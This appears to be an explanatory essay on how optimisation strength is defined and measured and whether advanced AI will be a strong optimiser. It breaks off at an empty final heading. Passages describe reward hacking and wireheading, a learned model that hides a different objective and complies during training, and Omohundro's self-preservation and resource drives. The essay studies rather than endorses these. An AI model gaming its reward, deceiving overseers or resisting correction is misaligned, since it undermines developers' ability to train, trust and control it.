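# Whether advanced artificial agents would be strong optimisers, and what that would mean for safety

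## What optimisation strength is and how it is measured

In everyday engineering, to optimise something is to adjust it until it does as well as possible by a stated standard. For example, a factory manager might lower the cost of each nail, or a program might find the number at which a function is smallest. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence use the word more widely, to cover any system that steers towards outcomes that its objective ranks highly, from varied starting points and despite disturbances. Such an optimiser may be a program, a company or a person building a house. Roughly, a strong optimiser reaches outcomes that would almost never happen if nothing were steering towards them.

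Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems will be strong optimisers. This matters for safety because a machine with a badly chosen goal may do much more damage if it pushes hard towards that goal than if it pushes weakly. *Defining optimization*, a wiki entry by the research group Dovetail, says that powerful AI is dangerous because it could push its surroundings hard towards particular outcomes. It also says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. There are several partial definitions, which disagree about simple cases, and a few numerical measures of strength.

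### Agents, objectives and rewards

Each morning, a courier firm's software might decide the order in which a van will visit ten addresses. The software is an agent, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. An objective is whatever ranks outcomes as better or worse for a given system. The firm owner's objective is for customers to get their parcels on time and undamaged.

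If the software knows exactly what each route will lead to, it only needs a ranking of outcomes. But traffic makes the outcomes uncertain. Suppose one route is certain to deliver eight parcels on time, while another crosses a bridge that may be shut, and delivers ten on time with probability 0.7 and only four with probability 0.3. The ranking puts ten above eight and eight above four, but that isn't enough to choose a route. The software needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It can then compare routes by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If each punctual parcel counts for one, the bridge route has an expected utility of 8.2 and the other route has 8, so in the standard theory a rational agent takes the bridge.

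Suppose the software now learns from experience. At noon every day it receives the number of parcels that the driver's scanner has logged as delivered. This number is its reward signal, which is the number a learning agent receives as feedback, as distinct from the state of the world that the number should reflect. It is also a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, and the two can differ. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way its designers did not want, as when the software has the driver scan all ten parcels before leaving the yard. Wireheading is the kind of reward hacking in which an agent takes control of the process that measures or delivers its reward, as the software would if it wrote ten deliveries into the log itself.

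Reward hacking is a long-known problem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases from language processing, reinforcement learning, supervised learning and artificial evolution, including agents that used bugs in a hand-written physics engine to "surf" on boxes. These anecdotes show that the problem occurs across the field, but not how often.

### Being optimised and optimising

The printed route card in the van's cab is a product of optimisation, but it does no searching itself. A program searched through possible routes, and the card records the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, makes the same point about a Toyota Corolla in his early essay *Optimization* (2008). Almost none of the possible arrangements of the car's roughly 10^29 atoms would make a vehicle, so its designers hit a very small target. The Corolla is optimised but not optimal, since better cars are possible.

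*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal process. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The distinction matters for AI because training is itself a search, which adjusts a network's parameters until the network scores well, and the resulting network may or may not be an optimiser too. If it searches for actions that serve an objective, it is a learned optimiser. The paper makes a comparison with evolution, which selected both plants and people. It describes plants as carrying out ready-made heuristics and people as making their own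 plans, some of which, such as not having children, serve evolution's objective badly.

Some things only look as if they are optimising. One can describe a ball rolling downhill as minimising its height, and with enough ingenuity one can describe anything in this way. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick perfectly maximises an objective that scores 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Such descriptions can be true but useless, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a test of when they are useful. Talking about goals is worthwhile when it lets an observer predict where a system will end up without predicting the steps, and when no simpler account does as well. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because an observer can predict the result without supposing that the coin has a goal. By contrast, someone who knows what the courier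 software is for can predict that the van will finish in good time without knowing which street it will turn into next.

Most of the safety debate relies on the definition in terms of steering, which is looser than the one in terms of internal search. A system might steer very effectively through habits learned in training, without searching internally. Hubinger and colleagues themselves leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for behaviour that pushes consistently in one direction.

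### Yudkowsky's measure in bits

Yudkowsky measures optimisation strength by how small the target is. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. In the courier example, ten addresses can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders, which the objective ranks from best to worst. If the software picks the fourth best, 4 orders are at least as good as the one chosen, including that order itself. This is 4 in 3,628,800, or one in 907,200. The strength is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction, which is 19.8 bits.

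An outcome that only one random try in a million would equal or beat scores 19.9 bits, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The worst possible route scores zero, the median route scores 1, and the best scores 21.8, which no software can exceed on this problem. The scale is logarithmic because raw probabilities quickly become too small to work with easily. For example, shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to match Shakespeare.

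The weakness of this measure is that counting routes assumes the addresses would be shuffled at random without the software, when an experienced driver would choose sensibly. If she would do at least as well as the software one morning in two, the same route scores only one bit when measured against her habits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each outcome if the agent does nothing or does something standard. This tidies the mathematics, but someone must now choose the default. One reader objected that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of optimisation needs that information before it can be applied. Researchers have chosen different defaults. *A Definition of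 Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists several from related work, including a world with no optimisation, an agent that takes no action, and an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

Comparing outcomes with and without the system also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had used the bottle cap to show that a thing can raise the value of some quantity without optimising for it. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* uses a device from philosophical debates about moral responsibility to argue the converse, that a thing can optimise for a quantity without making a difference to it. In a courier version of the example, a human dispatcher stands by, ready to issue the same route if the software fails. Removing the software would not change the route, even though the software did the optimising.

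The measure also leaves out how much better the result is. Stuart Armstrong remarks in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. If every possible route finishes between 11.40 and 11.45, customers gain almost nothing from the software's 19.8 bits. A reader replied that this is a fact about the problem rather than a fault in the measure, because some problems leave little room for improvement. Both are right, and for safety this means that a count of bits cannot be converted into an amount of benefit or harm.

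Including the sizes of improvements in the measure is difficult. A utility function is fixed only up to scale and shift. Doubling every number, or adding five to each, changes none of the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the measure either. MacDermott and Oldenziel tried measuring every outcome from the worst one, but anyone can then lower the score as far as they like by adding to the list a terrible outcome that never happens. Using only rankings also causes problems, as the bridge example showed. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes the general point that a ranking cannot compare an agent that has an equal chance of reaching the first or third best outcome with one that has an equal chance of reaching the second or fourth. A ranking also doesn't determine when to measure the outcome, and a route that is ahead at ten o'clock may be behind at noon. For uncertain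 outcomes, Yudkowsky suggests instead counting the plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's, which again requires a utility function.

### Strength, effort and efficiency

The bit measure does not account for the resources used to reach a result. One program might try all 3,628,800 routes and keep the best, while another rules out most of them by reasoning about the map, yet both score 21.8 bits. Critics said early on that, if resources do not count, brute-force search is the best optimiser. Armstrong answered that a score belongs to a whole system working in the world, with its hardware and deadlines, so a program still checking routes when the van has to leave scores nothing. This answers the objection for complete systems, but not for comparisons between two algorithms on paper.

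Optimisation strength is measured by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, with a smaller share meaning stronger optimisation. Optimisation effort is the search, computation or selection used to reach that outcome. Efficiency is strength relative to effort. Yudkowsky ties intelligence to efficiency. He calls natural selection stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies, because it had billions of years and whole ecosystems to work with.

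Yudkowsky first defined efficiency as optimisation strength divided by resources. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense and proposed using a production function, which describes how output varies with each input. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) concedes that the division was "handwaving" and gives a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. In a random search, doubling the number of tries adds only about one bit, so going from 40 bits to 80 would take about a trillion times as many tries, whereas the second mind needed only twice the computation. The formula is still reliable only for comparing systems with the same resources, where the one that gets the better result is more efficient.

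Bits are also a poor guide to difficulty. A reader of the same essay imagined two tasks, each requiring a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, the digits must alternate, which only two strings do, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task takes a musician, while a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky answered that the alternating task looks easy only because the reader's own mind has already found the short program. A searcher told only "right" or "wrong" after each attempt would find it the harder of the two. His reply is fair, and it confirms that a large number of bits on one narrow problem is no sign of general ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure tries to capture general ability by scoring an agent across many environments.

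### Flint's alternative: recovery from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines optimisation by how a system responds to interference rather than by how improbable its results are. An optimising system, in his sense, tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. His plainest example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. A building crew is also an optimising system in this sense, because it will rebuild a wall that someone takes down overnight.

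The courier firm also passes, provided the software keeps running, because the software plans a new route when a road closes. If the driver followed the printed card exactly, the van would get stuck at the barrier, even though the card and the software would have scored the same number of bits before the road closed.

Flint's definition counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, because the ball returns to the bottom after a push. Yudkowsky's test excludes it, because gravity explains the ball's motion and talk of goals adds nothing. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If the valley also contains a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball will get there even when someone builds a wall across the slope, so the ball and robot together optimise more strongly than the ball alone. A growing tree also counts, though it can't be divided into a part that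 optimises and a part that is optimised. Colliding billiard balls and orbiting satellites don't count, because neither returns to a target after a nudge. The bottle cap fails for two reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and a molecule that gets out shows no tendency to go back in.

Flint adds a property he calls retargetability, meaning that a tiny change can point a system at a different target while leaving it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no such change exists for the valley alone. This is close to the central worry about AI, that a system's objective is separate from the machinery that pursues it and can be wrong even when that machinery works perfectly.

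The definition has drawbacks. John Wentworth, another researcher, objected that it makes optimisation a process in time. It therefore excludes a program that finds a minimum in one step by solving an equation, though most people would call that program an optimiser. Flint replied that practical methods nearly always work by repeated improvement, even inside solutions that appear to take one step. Wentworth accepted this only for the sub-problems. Another reader noted that the definition doesn't specify how much smaller the target set must be than the starting set. It also doesn't yield a single number, because robustness varies with the kind of disturbance. For example, a self-driving car that can cope with being moved to another street will not cope with having its memory scrambled. For safety, though, recovery from disturbance is arguably the more telling property, since human attempts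 to stop or correct a machine are also disturbances.

### Measuring departure from a base policy

A default is easier to choose for language models. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output. The base policy, which can serve as the default, is the system's ordinary behaviour, often that of a model trained to imitate human text. Because it assigns a probability to every possible answer, an experimenter can apply some optimisation and measure how far the behaviour has moved.

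Optimisation strength is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the base policy. For each output drawn from the new policy, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws. It is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

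The simplest way to apply a known amount of optimisation is best-of-n sampling: draw n outputs from the base policy, score each one, keep the highest. The amount follows from a short calculation. Line up everything the base policy can produce from worst to best, and give each output a position u between 0 and 1, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. The best of n draws lands at or below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n, so the new policy favours position u over the base policy by a factor of n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and under best-of-n that last average comes to −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

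log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 64 samples, the departure from the base policy is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. For a thousand samples, it is only 5.9 nats. Effort grows in proportion to n, while the departure grows with the logarithm of n.

Many papers had treated the formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is an upper limit, and that it is close to the true divergence only when every output is improbable enough that the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Taking more samples can at most make the good answer certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. Long passages of text usually meet the condition, and so do van routes. For the best of 64 random orderings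 of ten addresses, with no ties, Beirami and colleagues' bound on the error works out at about 0.002 nats.

Yudkowsky's measure depends on how few outcomes are as good as the one reached, while KL divergence measures how far the whole pattern of behaviour has shifted, in any direction. The best of 64 random routes would have about 6.8 bits of optimisation on average by his measure, but a KL divergence of 4.6 bits. A policy could also move far from its base and gain nothing. Best-of-n sampling shifts behaviour only towards higher scores, so it is convenient for experiments on overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy so far that the true objective gets worse.

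Theorists often prefer to measure optimisation strength on a continuous scale. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that adjusts a starting distribution over outcomes, given a value function and a power k. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k rises, the expected value never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability gathers on outcomes close to the best available. The paper's main example multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e raised to k times its value, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one outcome is worth one unit more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when k is 1 and about 22,000 when k is 10.

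The same formula appears in the training of language models. Developers commonly reward a model for its score and penalise it by a fixed amount for every nat of divergence from the base policy. Beirami and colleagues explain that the formula gives exactly the best policy for this objective, with k equal to one divided by the penalty per nat, so halving the penalty doubles k.

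## The view that building intelligence means building an optimiser

One influential view defines intelligence as the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high by some objective, in many different circumstances. On this view, anyone who builds a more intelligent machine builds a stronger optimiser, whether or not they mean to. Two definitions support the view, a mathematical one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and an informal one by Yudkowsky.

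### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit people, dogs and chess computers. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, summarised their common core as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into an equation.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards take the place of instructions, because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or a simple program, but anyone can hand out a treat when it does the right thing. An environment is a full specification of how likely each observation and reward is after any history of moves. The universal intelligence of an agent is

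Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.

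There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, which they regard as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

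Two of their example games, slightly simplified, show how the sum works. In the alternation game, the agent presses "up" or "down" in each round, and in round k it earns 2^(−k) if its move differs from the previous one. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1/2, while one that keeps pressing the same button earns nothing.

In the slide game, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can either rest or climb. Resting in round k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent then slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k earns 2^(−k). Resting forever earns 1/32 + 1/64 + ..., or 1/16. Alternating between climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + ..., or 1/3.

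Suppose the shortest descriptions of the two games are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer). Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, and three simple agents score as follows.

| Agent | Reward in alternation game | Reward in slide game | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, always rests | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 |
| Alternates, climbs and slides | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 |
| Repeats one button, climbs and slides | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 |

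The agent that plays only the slide game well scores less than a sixth as much as the one that alternates but never climbs. Similarly, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learner that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in earlier work. Before each move, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is a theoretical ceiling that nobody can build, because no program can compute K in general and the calculation over all possible futures would be infeasible anyway. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in every environment where a general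 agent can achieve this.

By this definition, perfect intelligence is perfect maximisation of expected reward. But this result depends on what Legg and Hutter chose to measure. They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. The environment also sets the goal, so an agent must succeed under a great many different rewards to score highly. A high score is therefore evidence that the agent can pursue goals, but not that it carries any particular goal from one environment to the next.

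### Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and explains the phrase in three steps. He begins with the power to steer, which he also measures in bits. Deep Blue could steer a chessboard towards positions it labelled as wins while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Next he adds breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Last, he adds efficiency, which sets human engineers apart from natural selection.

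The LessWrong Wiki links Yudkowsky's definition to Legg and Hutter's. Most systems would rate similarly under both, but the two differ in how they treat efficiency. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, however absurd its design. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the size of the table would count heavily against it.

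Yudkowsky doesn't insist on his definition. He says he invented it for other purposes, and that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." He thinks the important notion for safety is a powerful optimisation process. He remarks in *Optimization* that if an AI wiped out humanity, it would be no comfort that the machine was "not really intelligent". An AI with very little ability to steer the future couldn't do much harm or much good.

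This is a sensible way to set up the problem, but it means we can no longer predict how future systems will behave from the definition of "intelligence" alone. If safety depends on steering, we need to know whether the systems that engineers call intelligent will steer strongly.

### Steering without intelligence, and intelligence without steering

An agent can become a stronger optimiser without becoming more intelligent. Suppose a man of no special talent learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that a penniless genius could not, but nobody would say he has become more intelligent. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence handles this case by dividing optimisation strength by the resources used, which include the bank balance. A later summary of his essay *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) divides instead by the amount of optimisation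 that had already gone into the system. Both corrections work, but only by making intelligence a different quantity from strength. An AI could likewise become a much stronger optimiser by acquiring money, computers or access to other systems, with no improvement in its reasoning.

An AI can also have a large effect on the world while scoring low as an optimiser. Suppose its only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. Success is worth about one bit of optimisation, because chance alone would achieve it half the time. The AI would score no more than that even if it vaporised the coin and then built huge machines to check that the coin was gone.

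A more serious objection is that a system can predict and understand the world without trying to change it. A program might estimate very accurately how long any delivery route will take without ever dispatching a van. Some theorists regard this kind of prediction as the core of intelligence. Legg and Hutter disagree, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". That is a good reason to test agents in environments they can affect, but it doesn't show that a system that only predicts lacks intelligence.

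Yudkowsky's better reply is that if a system can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips each action would lead to, then connecting its answers to something that acts on them creates an agent that seeks paperclips. Better answers make the agent more powerful. In the courier firm, a programmer would need only a few lines of code to run the estimator on every route and send the driver the fastest.

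The reply shows that a good predictor is close to being an optimiser, but not that it already is one. Someone still has to connect its predictions to the choice of a plan, and someone or something has to search for good plans. Trying every route is easy with ten addresses, but there are far too many possible thousand-step plans to try them all, and finding good ones may be harder than judging them. Even so, a developer with an excellent predictor has done much of the work of building a strong optimiser, and may finish it deliberately or through carelessness.

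### Two kinds of search in machine learning

In machine learning, "learning effective optimisation" could mean either the search that training makes over possible models or the search that a learned optimiser makes over possible actions. Every trained model, even one that only labels photographs, results from a search over models, but far fewer models need to search over actions.

Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a learned optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Their argument was theoretical, and they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also warned that researchers would find it hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser.

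Their main argument concerns variety. Suppose that training can supply P bits of optimisation, and that the model will face N kinds of task, each of which requires its own way of acting. If training spends everything on ready-made habits, each kind of task gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building a learned optimiser that supplies x bits of its own on whatever task it meets. Each kind of task then gets

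(P − f(x))/N + x.

The learned optimiser is worth building if x is greater than f(x)/N, which means N must be greater than f(x)/x. Say P is 1,000 bits, and a learned optimiser that supplies 10 bits per task takes 500 of them to build. The break-even point is then 500/10, or 50 kinds of task. With 10 kinds, habits alone give 100 bits per task, and building the optimiser lowers this to 60. With 100 kinds, habits alone give 10 bits per task, and building the optimiser raises this to 15.

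This fits the games the paper discusses. A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so search adds nothing. Chess and Go have so many possible positions that the best programs of the time searched through moves during play, using a procedure their designers had written by hand.

Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that each kind of task requires a completely separate policy, so a habit learned for one is useless for the rest. Real tasks overlap, which makes the effective number of kinds much smaller. A driver who has learned to avoid the ring road at five o'clock, for example, can use that habit on thousands of different rounds. The argument gives a reason to expect more internal search as tasks become more varied, but it doesn't establish how varied they must be.

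A further argument is that an optimiser can be simpler to describe than the behaviour it produces. Listing every turn on the correct path through a long maze takes many bits, whereas a general procedure for solving mazes is short. If training favours models with short descriptions, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver even when it uses only one maze. Training data that includes human behaviour may have a similar effect, because a model that predicts what people will do has to represent their planning, and could reuse the same machinery to make plans of its own.

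Other features of training favour habits over search. A penalty on running time favours responses learned during training, because searching for them later takes longer. Most training methods also improve a model in small steps, and a partial search procedure may not improve performance, so training may never reach a complete one. Memory, by contrast, favours search, because a model that can store intermediate results has more time to search. A language model that writes out its working before it answers has both a form of memory and more computation for each task, so on this argument it should be more likely to use search than the networks of 2019.

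### Habits that match search

A driver who has done the same round for twenty years may pick an excellent route without comparing any others. A trained model can likewise choose well without searching through options. Hubinger and colleagues say that when developers spend vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, training will generally do most of the optimisation in advance and leave a network of finely tuned heuristics. On familiar tasks, an observer who sees only the results may be unable to tell such a network from one that searches.

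The difference appears when conditions change, because software that searches can plan again, while a network of habits may need retraining. But habits can also be general, so a network that has learned to respond to every sort of roadworks will deliver its parcels in a town it has never seen.

This objection refutes the claim that capable systems must search internally. It is much weaker against the claim that they steer, because steering doesn't depend on internal search. Whether present models search internally has to be settled by experiments on them, and the answer matters for safety mainly because it affects how they would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

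### Why the learned objective may differ from the training objective

Even when training does produce a learned optimiser, that optimiser may have the wrong objective. Training selects models by their behaviour on the training tasks, and several objectives can produce the same behaviour on those tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for finding the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things would earn as much reward as one that seeks doors. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the red-seeking agent would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

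More information in the training environment doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants button presses and one that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so training doesn't favour either one.

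Training may even favour the proxy over the original objective, because working out from scratch what serves a distant objective takes a lot of computation, and a model with a good proxy built in can use that computation to make better plans. For example, evolution gave people a direct dislike of pain. Without it, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies work well as long as they stay linked to the original objective. A cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor until it discovers that it can fill the vacuum cleaner with soil from a potted plant instead.

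Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that has a different objective but understands what its developers are training it to do, and complies to further its own objective. Its good behaviour in training would then be no guide to what it would do later. None of these cases counts against the idea that training produces strong optimisers, since a robot that empties flowerpots is pursuing its objective well even though its owner wanted a clean floor.

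### Turner's argument about reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and textbooks often describe the result as an agent that tries to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In policy-gradient training, a widely used method, the training algorithm changes the agent's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The agent need not receive the reward as an input. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever inside it recognises rubbish, looks for it and puts it away.

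He concludes that such agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because its role is to shape the agent during training, not to measure how good each outcome is. If he is right, AIXI is a poor model of trained systems. AIXI calculates expected reward before every move, so reward is its goal by construction, whereas a network trained by reinforcement learning may contain no such calculation.

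Critics reply that the argument covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle which ones. Reward is most clearly the target for agents that plan by predicting the reward of each option. Turner presents his claim as one about policy-gradient training, and has withdrawn his supporting argument that an agent would form its main goals before it had any concept of reward. A language model has already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek them.

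Other possibilities lie in between. A formal model by de Font Reaulx treats reward signals as observations about what is valuable, so an agent could learn from rewards while aiming at the value behind them. Such an agent could also change its mind without any new reward, just as a person may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Researchers at OpenAI devised a test that trains a model on invented documents in which its grader and some other authority prefer different styles of code, so the model must choose whose preference to follow.

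Turner is right that calling a number "reward" doesn't make it the agent's goal, and this holds for every training method. Whether a given system comes to seek reward is an empirical question. But his argument is about which objective an agent acquires, not how strongly the agent pursues it, so an agent that doesn't seek reward may still be extremely good at getting rid of rubbish.

### Why training falls short of its stated objective

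In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) challenge the broader assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its specified objective. They compare the trained model with the best conceivable one and split the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because developers train on a finite sample of situations, which differs from what the model will encounter in use. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the parameters that best fit the sample. All three occur in practice, so the trained model almost certainly does not fully satisfy the objective, however carefully the developers specified it.

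The paper assumes that none of these errors can be negative, which is slightly too strong. A model that stops short of the best fit to its training data sometimes does better on new data, so optimisation error can be negative and offset some of the estimation error. But the errors would cancel exactly only by coincidence, so the conclusion still holds.

However, the conclusion that a model does not perfectly satisfy its objective is quite weak. The model could miss its objective by a tiny margin and still steer very strongly towards it, and the argument does not establish how large the margin is.

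Estimation error is the most important of the three for safety, because it can affect both what a model learns to do and how well it does it. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs. Most of the insects are among leaves, so the model learns to associate foliage with insects and may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. Most models that fit a finite set of examples would be wrong about some other cases, and neural networks' tendency to prefer simple patterns encourages such shortcuts. Larger models and datasets don't remove the problem entirely.

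Maier and colleagues add that developers can't express exactly what they want in a formal objective either. They argue that under strong optimisation, a gap between the intended objective and the learned one can lead to severe failures, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause them. They conclude that developers should accept a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. This conclusion assumes that further optimisation would produce agents capable of resisting control. The paper therefore gives reason to doubt that training produces the optimiser developers asked for, but it doesn't suggest that the optimiser would be weak.

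### The version of the claim that survives

The view holds as a claim about ability. A system that does well on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks either already steers outcomes strongly or could do so once someone connects its predictions to a search and a means of acting. Building general intelligence therefore means building most of what a strong optimiser needs. This is enough reason to take the danger of a badly chosen objective seriously, however we define intelligence.

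The same ability can serve very different objectives, or a new one for each task. Flint calls this property retargetability. For example, a chess program that searches for the moves with the highest evaluation will play to lose just as skilfully if a programmer reverses the sign of the evaluation.

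## The view that self-improvement and competition make agents stronger optimisers

Some researchers argue that an AI system that starts out with muddled goals, or pursues clear ones only weakly, wouldn't stay that way. If it can change itself, it has a reason to remove whatever stops it from achieving its goals. If it can't, its developers and their customers have their own reasons to make it more effective. On this view, the initial design hardly matters, because every capable agent comes under pressure to become a strong optimiser.

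### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He considers any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built it.

Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware, and the effects of those changes last. If the courier software finds a way to plan a round in half the time, it will plan every later round faster too. But a careless rewrite might leave the software trying to keep the van moving instead of delivering parcels, and all its later work would then serve the wrong goal. The system therefore has a reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before it alters anything, especially if its makers left those goals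 implicit in complicated code.

Goals can also conflict. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro imagines a chess robot that also plays draughts and must decide how much one game is worth against the other. A utility function settles every such conflict. He takes the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, to show that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, or else it can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. He argues that a system that can inspect its own workings will look for such weaknesses and repair them, provided the repairs don't take too many resources, and will end up close to the rational agent of economic theory.

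Competition also pushes agents to become more consistent, because rivals can profit from their inconsistencies. But rivals can exploit only the weaknesses they have found, whereas an AI that examines itself can also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves, meaning that wherever these systems start, they move closer to rationality as they gain resources. From the same premises, he predicts that self-improving systems would protect themselves and acquire resources.

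### What inconsistent choices cost

Suppose the courier software also decides which of three leased vans to use. It prefers van A to van B, B to C, and C to A. It begins with van C and £100, and the leasing company charges £1 per swap. The software swaps C for B, then B for A, then A for C. It now has the van it started with and £97. Its preferences haven't changed, so it keeps accepting the same three offers, and after 33 rounds it has van C and £1.

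No utility function over vans and money could produce these choices. If each pound counts as one unit of utility, the software pays for the first swap only if B is worth over 1 more than C. For the same reason, A must be worth over 1 more than B, and C over 1 more than A. The three differences should therefore add up to more than 3, but they add up to zero because each van's value is added once and subtracted once.

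Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Johan Gustafsson, 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. This can happen without anyone cheating the agent. In Omohundro's example, a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so burns fuel driving in circles.

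### Pressure from developers and customers

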